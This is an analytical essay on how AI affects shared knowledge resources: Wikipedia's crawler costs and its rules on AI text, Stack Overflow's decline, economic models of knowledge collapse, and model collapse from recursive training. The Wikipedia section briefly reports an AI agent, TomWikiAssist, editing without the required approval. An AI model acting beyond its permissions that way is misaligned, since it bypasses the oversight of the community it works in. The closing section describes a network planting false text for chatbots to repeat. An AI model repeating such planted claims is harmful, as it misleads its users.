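The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for downloads of images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which the foundation copies to data centers around the world. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from the foundation's central servers. On these figures, a page view by a bot causes more than three times as much expensive traffic as one by a person.

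Crawler traffic resembles Hardin's pasture more closely than anything in the cleanup work does. Each company keeps the benefit of the pages it copies, while the Wikimedia Foundation and its donors pay for the servers. Strictly speaking, the harm is congestion, since the server capacity is available again as soon as the crawlers leave.

The remedies are also easier, because the foundation can identify many crawlers and charge or block them. Wales wants AI companies to pay their "fair share" and says Wikipedia has signed agreements with several technology giants, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wikipedia has also begun to block crawlers that misbehave. Payments can buy more servers, but they won't by themselves produce volunteers with the language skills and subject knowledge to check articles.

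### Ostrom's conditions

Hardin would have expected a resource as open as Wikipedia to fail. Ostrom's research on long-lived commons suggests looking at its rules instead.

Clear boundaries are the weakest match. Wikipedia mostly lets newcomers edit at once. It does restrict particular powers, since only administrators can delete pages and bots need approval before they start. The approval rule gave editors a simple reason to block TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that was editing without permission. The March guideline adds a boundary around the text itself, but editors can't always tell which text falls outside it, because nothing in a finished sentence shows for certain who or what wrote it.

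Monitoring is a better match, since anyone can inspect every edit and the account that made it, but it can take much longer. A villager in Törbel could count a neighbor's cows at a glance, whereas a volunteer may need an evening to check whether one article's sources support it.

Penalties start small and grow, as Ostrom would advise. Under the cleanup guide, volunteers first talk to a suspected AI user and explain the rules. If that fails, they can take the case to a public noticeboard, and an administrator can eventually block the account. Volunteers need more evidence than writing style before they punish anyone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. These steps suit students and regular editors, who have something to lose, but someone paid to promote a company can abandon the account and open another, as curl's reporters did.

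Settling a dispute over a page takes little effort. If someone nominates a page for speedy deletion, its creator can press a button and explain why it should stay. If an administrator deletes it anyway, the creator can write to that administrator or ask other editors to review the decision.

Editors wrongly accused of adding AI text can find it hard to clear their names. In the forum discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article. They say they complained to English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which decides serious disputes, and to the Wikimedia Foundation, and that both turned the complaint away. This is only one side of one case. But as the share of AI text grows, volunteers will have to make more of these accusations, including some against experienced editors whose help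 they need.

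## Stack Overflow: a commons that shrinks because people stop contributing

curl, arXiv and Wikipedia receive more text than their volunteers can easily check. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has the opposite problem, because people have almost stopped writing for it. The old answers are still there for anyone to read. Any harm comes from the questions and answers that nobody posts anymore.

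### How one programmer's problem became a public record

A programmer who is stuck posts a description of the problem, usually with some code, and tags it with the programming language and tools. Other users reply, and readers vote the answers up or down. Anyone who later searches for the same problem can find the solution. Since 2008, users have built up roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). A Creative Commons license lets anyone copy and reuse the posts with credit.

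People who ask questions mostly want to solve their own problem, and the archive is a by-product. In an example with invented numbers, an answer is worth 3 to the programmer who asks, posting the question takes effort worth 1, and later readers gain 5 in total. The programmer posts and comes out 2 ahead. If a chatbot then offers the same answer for effort worth 0.1, the programmer comes out 2.9 ahead by using it, but no later reader sees the answer. Those readers' loss is an externality, though a small one if they can get the same answer from a chatbot themselves.

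### The 25% fall

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. To estimate its effect, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at then. Users of the other two, the Russian edition of Stack Overflow and the Chinese programming site Segmentfault, had no official access to ChatGPT. Anything that reduced posting on all five sites would cancel out in the comparison.

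By the end of April 2023, activity on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. The fall averaged 15% over the first six months. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, though this estimate is less certain.

The comparison cannot rule out causes that affected only Stack Overflow, where weekly posts had already dropped from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, show how an existing trend can be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT. They repeated their own analysis of Reddit at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found "effects" as large as the published ones. When they compared Reddit's advice communities with its hobby communities over the same months, they could rule out a fall in posts of more than 3.4% in the first six months.

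The Reddit result does not refute the one for Stack Overflow, because people may still have wanted human advice about leases and illnesses when they no longer wanted it about code. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also allowed for each site's earlier trend, and their estimates held up, though the exact figure of 25% is somewhat uncertain.

### From a million questions to a few thousand

The later decline is so large that the exact size of the first drop matters less. PPC Land gives these counts from the site's public database:

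| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January–July 2026 | 12,322 |

In July 2026, people asked 1,442 questions on Stack Overflow, or about 47 a day. The counts exclude deleted questions, so they change over time. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, but by August 2026 that count had fallen to 3,314, presumably because of deletions.

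AI is probably the main cause of the decline, but no study has determined how much of it AI caused. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the decline began long before ChatGPT, and that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's AI policy also make AI's effect harder to isolate. Newcomers had complained of hostile treatment for years, but people still asked more than 1.3 million questions in 2022. In 2025, they asked 92% fewer.

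The decline may also reinforce itself. Experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that this is because a smaller audience gave them less recognition for answering. Fewer answers in turn give users less reason to ask questions.

Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers on December 5, 2022 (*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, 2026). The moderators explained that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and that volunteers could not keep up with checking thousands of them. The ban addressed pollution and the strain on those volunteers, but it could not get people to ask questions in public, so even perfect enforcement would not have prevented the decline in contributions.

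### Were the missing questions worth having?

Most of the lost questions were probably not repeats, which the archive could have lost with little harm. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates made up only about 3% of posts. They also found no drop in the share of questions that readers voted down, which would have fallen if ChatGPT had mainly replaced bad questions.

In research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Neha Sharma and Simin Li counted a question as new if its tags had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions with new tag combinations rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. So at first, chatbots mostly replaced questions on existing topics.

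That pattern can't have lasted. If 1,672 questions are 3.9% of the earlier number, the site had been receiving about 43,000 new combinations a month. By July 2026 it was receiving 1,442 questions a month in total, so most of the new combinations must have disappeared too.

The difficulty of questions changed similarly. Han, Kim and colleagues (*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, 2026) used a language model to sort 54,600 Python programming questions into three levels of difficulty. Between ChatGPT's release and November 2025, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

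Advanced questions rose as a share of the total, but their number fell. Across 30 programming languages, Han and colleagues found that the total number of questions had fallen about 80% below its earlier trend. Combining the two results, for every 100 questions that the old trend would have produced, there were once roughly 33 basic and 15 advanced ones. By late 2025 there were roughly 1 basic and 11 advanced.

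The archive already answers many basic questions, so losing new ones probably does little damage. Losing advanced questions is more serious, especially those about tools that did not exist when earlier users wrote their answers.

### A stock that nobody is using up

Too few people add to Stack Overflow's archive as it goes out of date. This is a problem of under-provision rather than overuse, because reading or copying the archive doesn't deplete it.

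Suppose, using invented numbers, that an archive loses 10% of its value each year because software changes, and contributors add 10 units of value a year. Its value settles at 100 units, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain. If contributions fall by a quarter, to 7.5 units a year, it settles at 75, even though nobody has removed anything or added bad text.

The damage takes time to appear. If contributions to this archive fell by 92%, as Stack Overflow's questions did between 2022 and 2025, the archive would eventually settle at 8 units. After three years, though, it would still contain 75, so a programmer using it then might reasonably think it was doing fine.

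### The paradox of reuse

Reusing an archive's contents elsewhere can still reduce the visits that keep it going, which researchers call the paradox of reuse. Vincent and Pham, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, trace the worry to around 2015, when Google began showing information from Wikipedia in answer boxes without crediting it. Readers who got the answer from Google had no reason to visit Wikipedia, where some of them might have become editors or donors. Adding links was a fairly simple remedy, but the first chatbots didn't include them.

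In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, Huang and Siddarth (2023) applied the paradox to generative AI soon after ChatGPT appeared. They warned that people might stop visiting the sites that supplied the training data, or stop sharing their work for fear that AI would replace them. Among other remedies, they proposed that AI companies contribute high-quality data to the commons.

Some evidence supports the first step, the loss of visits. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites an estimate that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cut daily traffic to affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) argues that lost visits can reduce the supply of content even on sites without advertising, because writers get less recognition. But this second step, from fewer visits to less content, is harder to measure because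 most readers never contributed anything.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Fewer public answers would matter less if everyone could get equally good private ones. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) explains how replacing public answers with private ones could still go wrong in the long run.

In their model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. The two are complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. The model also treats context-specific knowledge as worthless without general knowledge, as a careful record of symptoms would be to a doctor who misunderstands the disease.

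The same effort produces both private and public signals. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug learns how to repair their own system, which is a private signal. They also produce a "thin" public signal, a small piece of information about the software that could help others. The community pools these public signals, while some of its existing knowledge goes out of date. Because one person's contribution barely changes the total, people consider only the private benefit when deciding how hard to work.

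AI advice enters the model as another source of context-specific knowledge. Since it tells the engineer how to repair the system, there is less reason to investigate. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both the general and the specific question, so the chances multiply. With invented numbers:

| | Right about the general question | Right about the specific case | Decision succeeds |
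|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI advice | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Soon after it arrives | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| After general knowledge has declined | 50% | 90% | 45% |

In every period of this example, each person does better by using the advice than by refusing it. The table leaves out the effort people save, which the full model counts as a benefit.

### The threshold for collapse

How far general knowledge falls depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people's effort responds to the reward for it. A 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by about a third if it is 4.

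In the model, the critical value is 4. When very little general knowledge remains, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it by three quarters. But people also put in less effort, because context-specific knowledge is worth less to them after the halving.

| Elasticity of effort | Effort people make after knowledge halves | Result when little knowledge is left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One half of the earlier level | Knowledge recovers |
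| 4 | One quarter | Borderline |
| 6 | One eighth | Knowledge keeps falling |

With an elasticity below 4, more accurate AI advice lowers general knowledge, but the community still settles at some level above zero. Above 4, a community can keep a high level of general knowledge only if it starts with enough. Otherwise, its general knowledge falls to zero. More accurate advice raises the starting amount needed to avoid this, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero in every community. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. The AI advice remains accurate, but people can no longer use it.

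Welfare can fall even without a tipping point. More accurate advice helps people directly, but further improvements help less once the advice is already good, while each loss of general knowledge does more harm as less of it remains. Under a technical condition on how much people initially know about their own case, long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI advice up to some level, then falls. That level may be zero, in which case any AI advice lowers long-run welfare.

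Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator that deliberately makes AI advice less precise. If general knowledge is already too low, the regulator first blocks the advice completely, then allows it up to the best level of accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that this is politically possible, since no company wants to make its own product worse and countries would have to agree on a limit. A regulator would also need to know the best level, which nobody has estimated.

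### Sharing more of what people learn

Another remedy in the model, which doesn't require worse AI, is to let more people share knowledge with each other. Acemoglu and colleagues divide people into "islands" whose members share knowledge only among themselves. If two islands merge, each person's effort adds to a stock that twice as many people can use. People also put in more effort, because they gain more from it when they have more general knowledge to combine it with.

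Larger islands always raise long-run welfare in the model, while more accurate advice does not always do so. Larger islands also raise the accuracy that AI can reach before knowledge collapses. The returns diminish, however, and once islands are very large, each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount of protection.

Stack Overflow joined many small islands together, so an engineer in one company could use what a stranger in another had worked out. Its decline may therefore mean that people are sharing less, even if they are still learning as much. The basic model leaves out this possible harm because it keeps the size of the islands fixed when AI arrives.

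AI could also help people share. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that an assistant could help a developer turn a one-off fix into documentation that others can use. Each hour of human effort would then add more to public knowledge. Someone would still have to check the documentation, and curl and Wikipedia are already short of reviewers.

### Websites that depend on visits

Many sites pay their writers with money from visits. Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, models an AI system that answers questions well but sends too few readers to the pages it draws on. Visits also reveal something about a page's quality. An AI company that gives too little weight to future content will send too little traffic, and sites may not earn enough to keep publishing information that is expensive to produce. This can happen even if the sources are truthful, the answers are accurate and users behave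 rationally.

Suppose, for example, that a guide to renting an apartment costs $100 a year to keep up to date and earns 12 cents from each of 1,000 visits (invented numbers). The owner makes a $20 profit. If AI answers remove 40% of the visits, income falls to $72, which is less than the upkeep, and the owner stops updating the guide. That reduction is realistic for some searches. PPC Land reports a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by 39.8% when they appeared.

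The loss of quality signals adds a feedback loop. With fewer visits to learn from, ordinary search engines get worse at finding good pages, so people rely even more on AI answers. Chan therefore thinks money alone is not enough. In the example, a $48 royalty would replace the guide's lost income, but nobody would learn which parts readers found useful. Chan's remedies include both royalties and audits to replace the missing information.

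*When Search Eats the Web* presents a similar model in which high-quality publishers can leave the commons, so what remains open gets worse. It cites evidence that large publishers lose traffic when they block AI crawlers, so leaving hurts them. It also mentions a more hopeful model, in which AI takes over the easy tasks and training it on users' contributions can raise overall quality.

Royalties fit commercial publishers better than Stack Overflow, whose users write for free. Paying the site's owner does not give these volunteers a reason to return. OpenAI made an agreement with the company in 2024, but the number of questions fell by 73% the following year.

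### Can AI produce general knowledge itself?

Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection to the collapse model is that AI can add to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. If AI produces enough of this knowledge, people can contribute less without the total falling.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. In one extension of their model, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period, so the total can't fall to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers the total. In a second extension, better AI also improves the pooling of human knowledge, and their main result still holds as long as this improvement isn't too fast.

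The objection is still reasonable because the first extension keeps AI's own contribution fixed while its advice improves. If the same progress also produces more discoveries, general knowledge could rise as the advice becomes more accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI can create real novelty where there is a mechanical check, as in games and formal proofs. Programming has such a check only in part, since running the code can show that a repair works today, but not that the explanation is right or that the repair is safe in another setting.

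### How much less will people learn?

The critical elasticity is 4, but nobody knows the actual elasticity. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate it. Kallel and El Louadi say everything depends on it, and they expect it to vary by occupation. Doctors have to meet licensing rules and can be sued, so they may keep learning even when AI advice is good. Someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work may stop trying to learn once the AI can fix it.

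Stack Overflow's figures can't settle this because they measure how much people share, and a programmer may study a problem for hours with a chatbot without posting anything. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI tools at different times, but that comparison would also mainly measure visible contributions.

The model also assumes that everyone lives for one period and is then replaced by identical people who inherit only the community's public knowledge. Real generations overlap and may differ. Programmers who trained before chatbots can use what they know for decades and teach it to others, which would delay a collapse but could hide its early stages.

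Newcomers may learn less, because AI now answers the easy questions that beginners used to practice on. Han and colleagues worry about losing this entry point, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level work interrupts the transfer of unwritten skills. But a beginner who can ask a chatbot anything might learn faster than one who feared a rude reply on Stack Overflow.

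### Answers that move into private hands

Questions no longer posted on one site may have moved elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi point to private chats and companies' internal wikis, which researchers can't easily observe. *Coding Alone?*, a study of GitHub, found that individual developers' output had become less closely tied to their participation in public exchanges such as reviews and comments. This fits the idea that people are still working but doing more of it out of public view.

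AI tools have also kept improving while contributions to Stack Overflow have fallen. This counts against the simplest version of the paradox of reuse, in which AI soon gets worse because it loses its sources. The harm may be delayed, since the old archive is still available, and models trained on AI output may have other problems. But AI companies also get new human data from people's conversations with their products.

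Vincent and Pham describe Stack Overflow's decline as a "quasi-enclosure", a term they take from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. They reject both the view that the decline doesn't matter because coding agents are better and the view that AI is simply destroying the commons. When someone fixes a bug with an AI agent, the company behind it may keep a record and use it to train the next model, unless the user has opted out. Other users then benefit from that work through the model. People are still helping one another, but through a club good, since the company can exclude anyone who doesn't pay.

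Vincent and Pham argue that this can look like a public good for now because companies offer free or subsidized access. They think it may even serve more people than Stack Overflow did, including many who would never have contributed to a public site. But a company can raise its prices or withdraw the service at any time. Stack Overflow is also a private company, though anyone can keep a copy of its archive and republish it under the license.

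This account fits the evidence better than either extreme, although Vincent and Pham do not measure how much users' conversations improve the models. A conversation also lacks the votes and corrections that strangers add to a public answer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also worry about competition, because the companies with the most users get the most private data while the public data available to their rivals shrinks.

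Vincent and Pham propose letting users export and share their AI conversations, by law if necessary, and supporting public computing services so that access doesn't depend on one company's prices. Sharing the conversations would rebuild part of the public record, but many contain an employer's code or personal details, which someone would have to remove before publication.

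## Training data: when AI text is fed back into AI

Developers trained the first chatbots largely on text that people had written for one another, including the archives of Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. Newer models are trained on a web that also contains the output of older ones. A training program doesn't get tired as a volunteer does, so the claimed harm is to the stored text rather than to anyone's attention. Training data is therefore the most direct test of the pollution version of Hardin's model, in which people who post AI text spoil the web for everyone who later learns from it.

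### How much of the web is AI-written?

Recent estimates of how much web text is AI-generated range from 10% to 50%. The lowest comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026), which examined English pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used the same archive but covered 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for its detectors' mistakes. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) sampled newly published English websites from the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, counted only articles and lists.

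| Study | What it counted | Detector | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | Open Pangram | July 2026 | 10% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages, old and new | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | August 2026 | 24% (33% for English-only pages) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Pangram v3 | Mid-2025 | 35% |
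| Graphite | New English articles | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | Early 2026 | 50% |

Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the age of the text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, which is close to the estimate for new websites. The estimate for articles is the highest, probably because companies publish them in bulk to attract visitors from search engines.

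The Pew study put the AI share of English pages at 10%, while another study put it at 33%. Both sampled the whole archive within weeks of each other, so the age of the text can't explain the difference. Both also used the same detector, but apparently with different settings. It flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 in the Pew study and 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the other. A stricter setting wrongly flags less human writing but misses more AI text, and only the second study adjusted for the text its detector missed. It is unclear whether these differences account for the whole gap.

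Even the highest estimate is well below a 2022 forecast by Europol, the European Union's police agency. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), Europol expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026.

AI text is also unevenly spread. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimated that it appears on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, 11.6% of pages from the most-linked sites, and about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites. A developer who favors well-linked sites when collecting training data will therefore take in less AI text.

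Dolezal and colleagues compared 33 monthly samples and found no significant link between the share of AI text and the rate of false statements. However, AI-written pages were more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages were, with an average similarity score 33% higher. Three quarters of the Americans they surveyed thought they were seeing more false information as AI text spread. The respondents may be right, since 33 samples could miss a modest effect, but the clearest change so far is that the web is becoming more uniform.

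### Model collapse in the simplest case

Model collapse is a decline in the quality of AI models as they train on the output of earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over generations: limited samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. A simple example shows that limited samples alone are enough to cause collapse.

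Suppose that people's heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean).

1. Measure *M* people.
2. Fit a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make these measurements most probable.
3. Discard the measurements and draw *M* imaginary people from the fitted curve.
4. Fit a new curve to the imaginary people, and repeat.

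The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This comes out slightly too small, because a sample's mean lies closer to its members than the true mean does. On average, the squared distance from the true mean is σ², and the squared error of the sample mean is σ²/*M*. The expected fitted variance is the difference between them:

σ² − σ²/*M* = σ² · (*M* − 1)/*M*

With *M* = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 rounds. The loss affects extreme values most. If the mean stayed the same and the variance fell by exactly this much, a height that one person in 740 originally exceeded would be exceeded by only about one in 2.8 million.

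The mean, however, moves a little in a random direction each round, and nothing pulls it back. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes this as a random walk with smaller steps for larger samples. Quadrupling the sample size halves the typical step. In the height example, the expected squared drift after 100 rounds equals the variance lost, which is 63% of the original variance. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* likewise finds that drift and shrinkage contribute equally to the total loss of information.

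Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* corrects the average shrinkage, but the variance still collapses, as Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) note in *Collapse or Thrive?* This happens because random errors multiply from round to round. Suppose each round multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance (invented numbers). The average factor is 1, but one round of each leaves 0.75 of the original variance. Over many rounds, the variance shrinks toward zero in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up.

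### From heights to language

Text can lose its rare cases in the same way. Suppose that one page in 1,000 describes a rare disease, and a model writes 1,000 new pages, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. If that happens and the next model trains only on those pages, it can't learn about the disease, and neither can any later model in the chain.

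Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous with experiments they released in 2023, a version of which they published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained OPT-125M, a very small language model by today's standards, on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. *Nature* covered the work prominently, and news outlets compared the process to inbreeding and poison.

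The language results were less dramatic than the coverage suggested. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the models' error in predicting real text rose at first, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later models did generate some strange text that the first model would never have produced.

Whether a model has collapsed depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers. Some require error to grow without limit, some count any increase, and others concern the loss of rare cases. In an experiment on images of faces, error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while another team cited the same graph as evidence that collapse can be avoided.

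Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how long collapse takes using a model that repeatedly draws *D* items from a list of possible outcomes and uses their proportions for the next draw. If all *N* outcomes are equally likely at first, the expected number of rounds before only one remains is proportional to *D* · log *N*. With perhaps a quadrillion words and word fragments of public text available, people could train trillions of models before total collapse. But rare items disappear much earlier, so this estimate is reassuring only about total collapse.

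### When new text joins the old

The early experiments discarded all the old data after each round, whereas the real web mostly keeps old text and adds new text to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proved that when data accumulates this way, the error of linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data, stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow. *Context Collapse* (2026) extended this result from the average run to virtually every run.

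Kazdan and colleagues proved something similar for the normal distribution. If each round adds *n* new samples to the old ones, the expected variance settles at this share of the original:

sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

With *n* = 100 this is about 98%, even after infinitely many rounds, because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The second batch is half of the data, the third is a third, and so on, and the variance lost in round *k* is only about 1/(*nk*²). The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so with *n* = 100 the total loss stays below 2%. The original measurements eventually become a negligible share of the data, but the batches from the early rounds, which resemble them, also remain.

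Kazdan and colleagues then tested language models from Google's Gemma 2 family on about 12,500 examples of following instructions. Quality got worse over successive rounds of training when synthetic examples replaced the old ones, but not when they were added to the old ones. The team also tried keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size, as a developer with a limited budget might do. Error rose more than when models trained on all the data, then usually leveled off.

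Accumulation prevents runaway error, but AI text can still do harm, depending on how much good human text a developer already has. When Kazdan and colleagues had more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made the model worse. In that range, a dataset of only real examples could beat a mixed one containing ten times as many real examples. With 1,024 or fewer, adding a modest number of synthetic examples helped.

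*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (2026) is less reassuring. It proves that a chain of models can't avoid collapse without outside help, and that adding a steadily shrinking share of real data to each generation eventually fails to prevent it. This seems to contradict the accumulation results, in which the real share also shrinks. The results probably differ because accumulation also keeps the early synthetic data, which are still close to the original data.

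*Break Step* (2026) found that language models lost diversity quickly when the software reused the same random draws in every generation. With fresh draws, five of eight models declined only slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. Reusing random draws, which is avoidable, may therefore explain part of the rapid collapse in such experiments, but not all of it.

Developers also train models on the output of other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes only from stable sources, but it collapses if an unstable model contributes to its data, even indirectly through several other models.

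### Text made for training

Developers also produce synthetic text on purpose. Microsoft used large amounts of it to train its Phi-4 model, released in December 2024. A developer who generates text chooses the topics and knows which model wrote it, unlike one who collects unlabeled pages from the web. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect mainly pre-training, the long first stage in which a model reads huge amounts of text. Later stages mostly use newly generated data or data from tasks the model performs.

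Filtering can make AI text better than the average output of the model that wrote it. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 solutions to programming problems, and 800 are correct. An automatic test accepts 95% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. The next model then trains on 760 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 20% to under 3%. The test adds information that the first model lacked, and the collapse theorems allow for this kind of outside help.

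But testing for correctness doesn't protect variety. If 95% of the correct solutions use one method, about 95% of the accepted ones will too, and a rarer method can disappear by chance, as the rare disease did. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes how repeated self-training can concentrate a model's code in a few dominant patterns.

A selection step can also remove something important. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies a procedure that first selects factors and then fits a model to them. If it omits a factor that matters, keeping all the old data doesn't guarantee a small error, because the fitted model doesn't include that factor. A text filter that rejects unusual writing could have the same effect.

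### When AI feeds people's beliefs back to them

People read AI answers, adopt some of them and write new text that later AI models learn from. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. Their model is different from the model of knowledge collapse.

Each person begins with an independent, imperfect estimate of some fact, and the best group estimate is the simple average. People then repeatedly revise their estimates toward those of the people they listen to, until everyone agrees. If members of a large group listen mostly to one another, their early estimates count for too much in the final consensus.

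An AI system joins the conversation. Its output at time *t* is *a*(*t*), and *m*(*t*) is the weighted average of people's beliefs in its training data. It updates as follows:

*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ · *a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ) · *m*(*t*)

When ρ is low, the system quickly follows what people currently believe. People in turn give the system's output a weight of β and the people around them a weight of 1 − β.

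In an example with invented numbers, two thirds of people belong to a majority group, everyone is four times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to an outsider, and ρ and β are both one half.

| | Weight of the majority's original estimates in the consensus |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 67% |
| No AI | 75% |
| AI with 67% of its training weight on the majority | 69% |
| AI with 90% of its training weight on the majority | 85% |

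Representative training data improves the consensus, while data that favors the majority makes it worse. An AI system's designers may not know how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether one set of training weights can improve learning across a range of these conditions. They prove that some range of weights works under all the conditions considered if the system updates more slowly than a threshold speed. Above that speed, almost none does, because the system keeps absorbing beliefs that its own earlier answers have shaped.

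This standard is demanding, because a fast system could help in a particular society even if no design is safe for every society. People in the model also get no new evidence after the start, whereas real people can discover that a shared belief is wrong.

The other main result compares one global AI system with local ones, each trained on the group that knows most about a topic. The local systems improve learning on every topic. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because weights that suit one group's expertise don't suit the other's. The local systems' advantage depends on the model's assumption that they draw on the right experts.

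Here the damage comes from the loss of independent opinions. A thousand pages that repeat one chatbot's answer may look like a thousand confirmations, but they provide only as much evidence as one. Even if every page is accurate, the repetition can make it harder to tell how much evidence there is.

### Who pollutes, and who pays?

O'Hara and Hall (2026) use the word "pollucination" for feeding AI output into later systems, in a paper of the same name. They argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) increases the demand for data and so pollutes the "data commons". They call the result a tragedy of the commons but deny that rational self-interest drives it, because they think the race is based on false premises. They propose virtue ethics and responsible AI as a remedy but doubt that the industry will adopt it.

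Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience and would have doubted it too. His model also doesn't require the actors to be right about what they will gain. A herdsman who overestimates the price of beef still adds cows, so companies that overestimate their gains could also behave as the model predicts.

A bigger difficulty is that the people who post AI text are often not the people who train on it. Suppose a shop saves $50 by having a chatbot write a product page, and the page adds a tenth of a cent to the filtering costs of each of 20 AI developers (invented numbers). That cost is an externality because the shop pays none of it. But the total damage is only 2 cents, and Hardin's tragedy requires the damage to exceed the gain.

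Nobody has measured the real figures. The damage would be larger if it included harm to readers who believe a false page or can't find a better one. For AI training alone, the research on accumulation gives little reason to think that an ordinary AI-written page does more harm than good.

### False text planted for chatbots

Some people post false text so that machines will repeat it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so researchers suspect they are aimed at search engines and chatbots.

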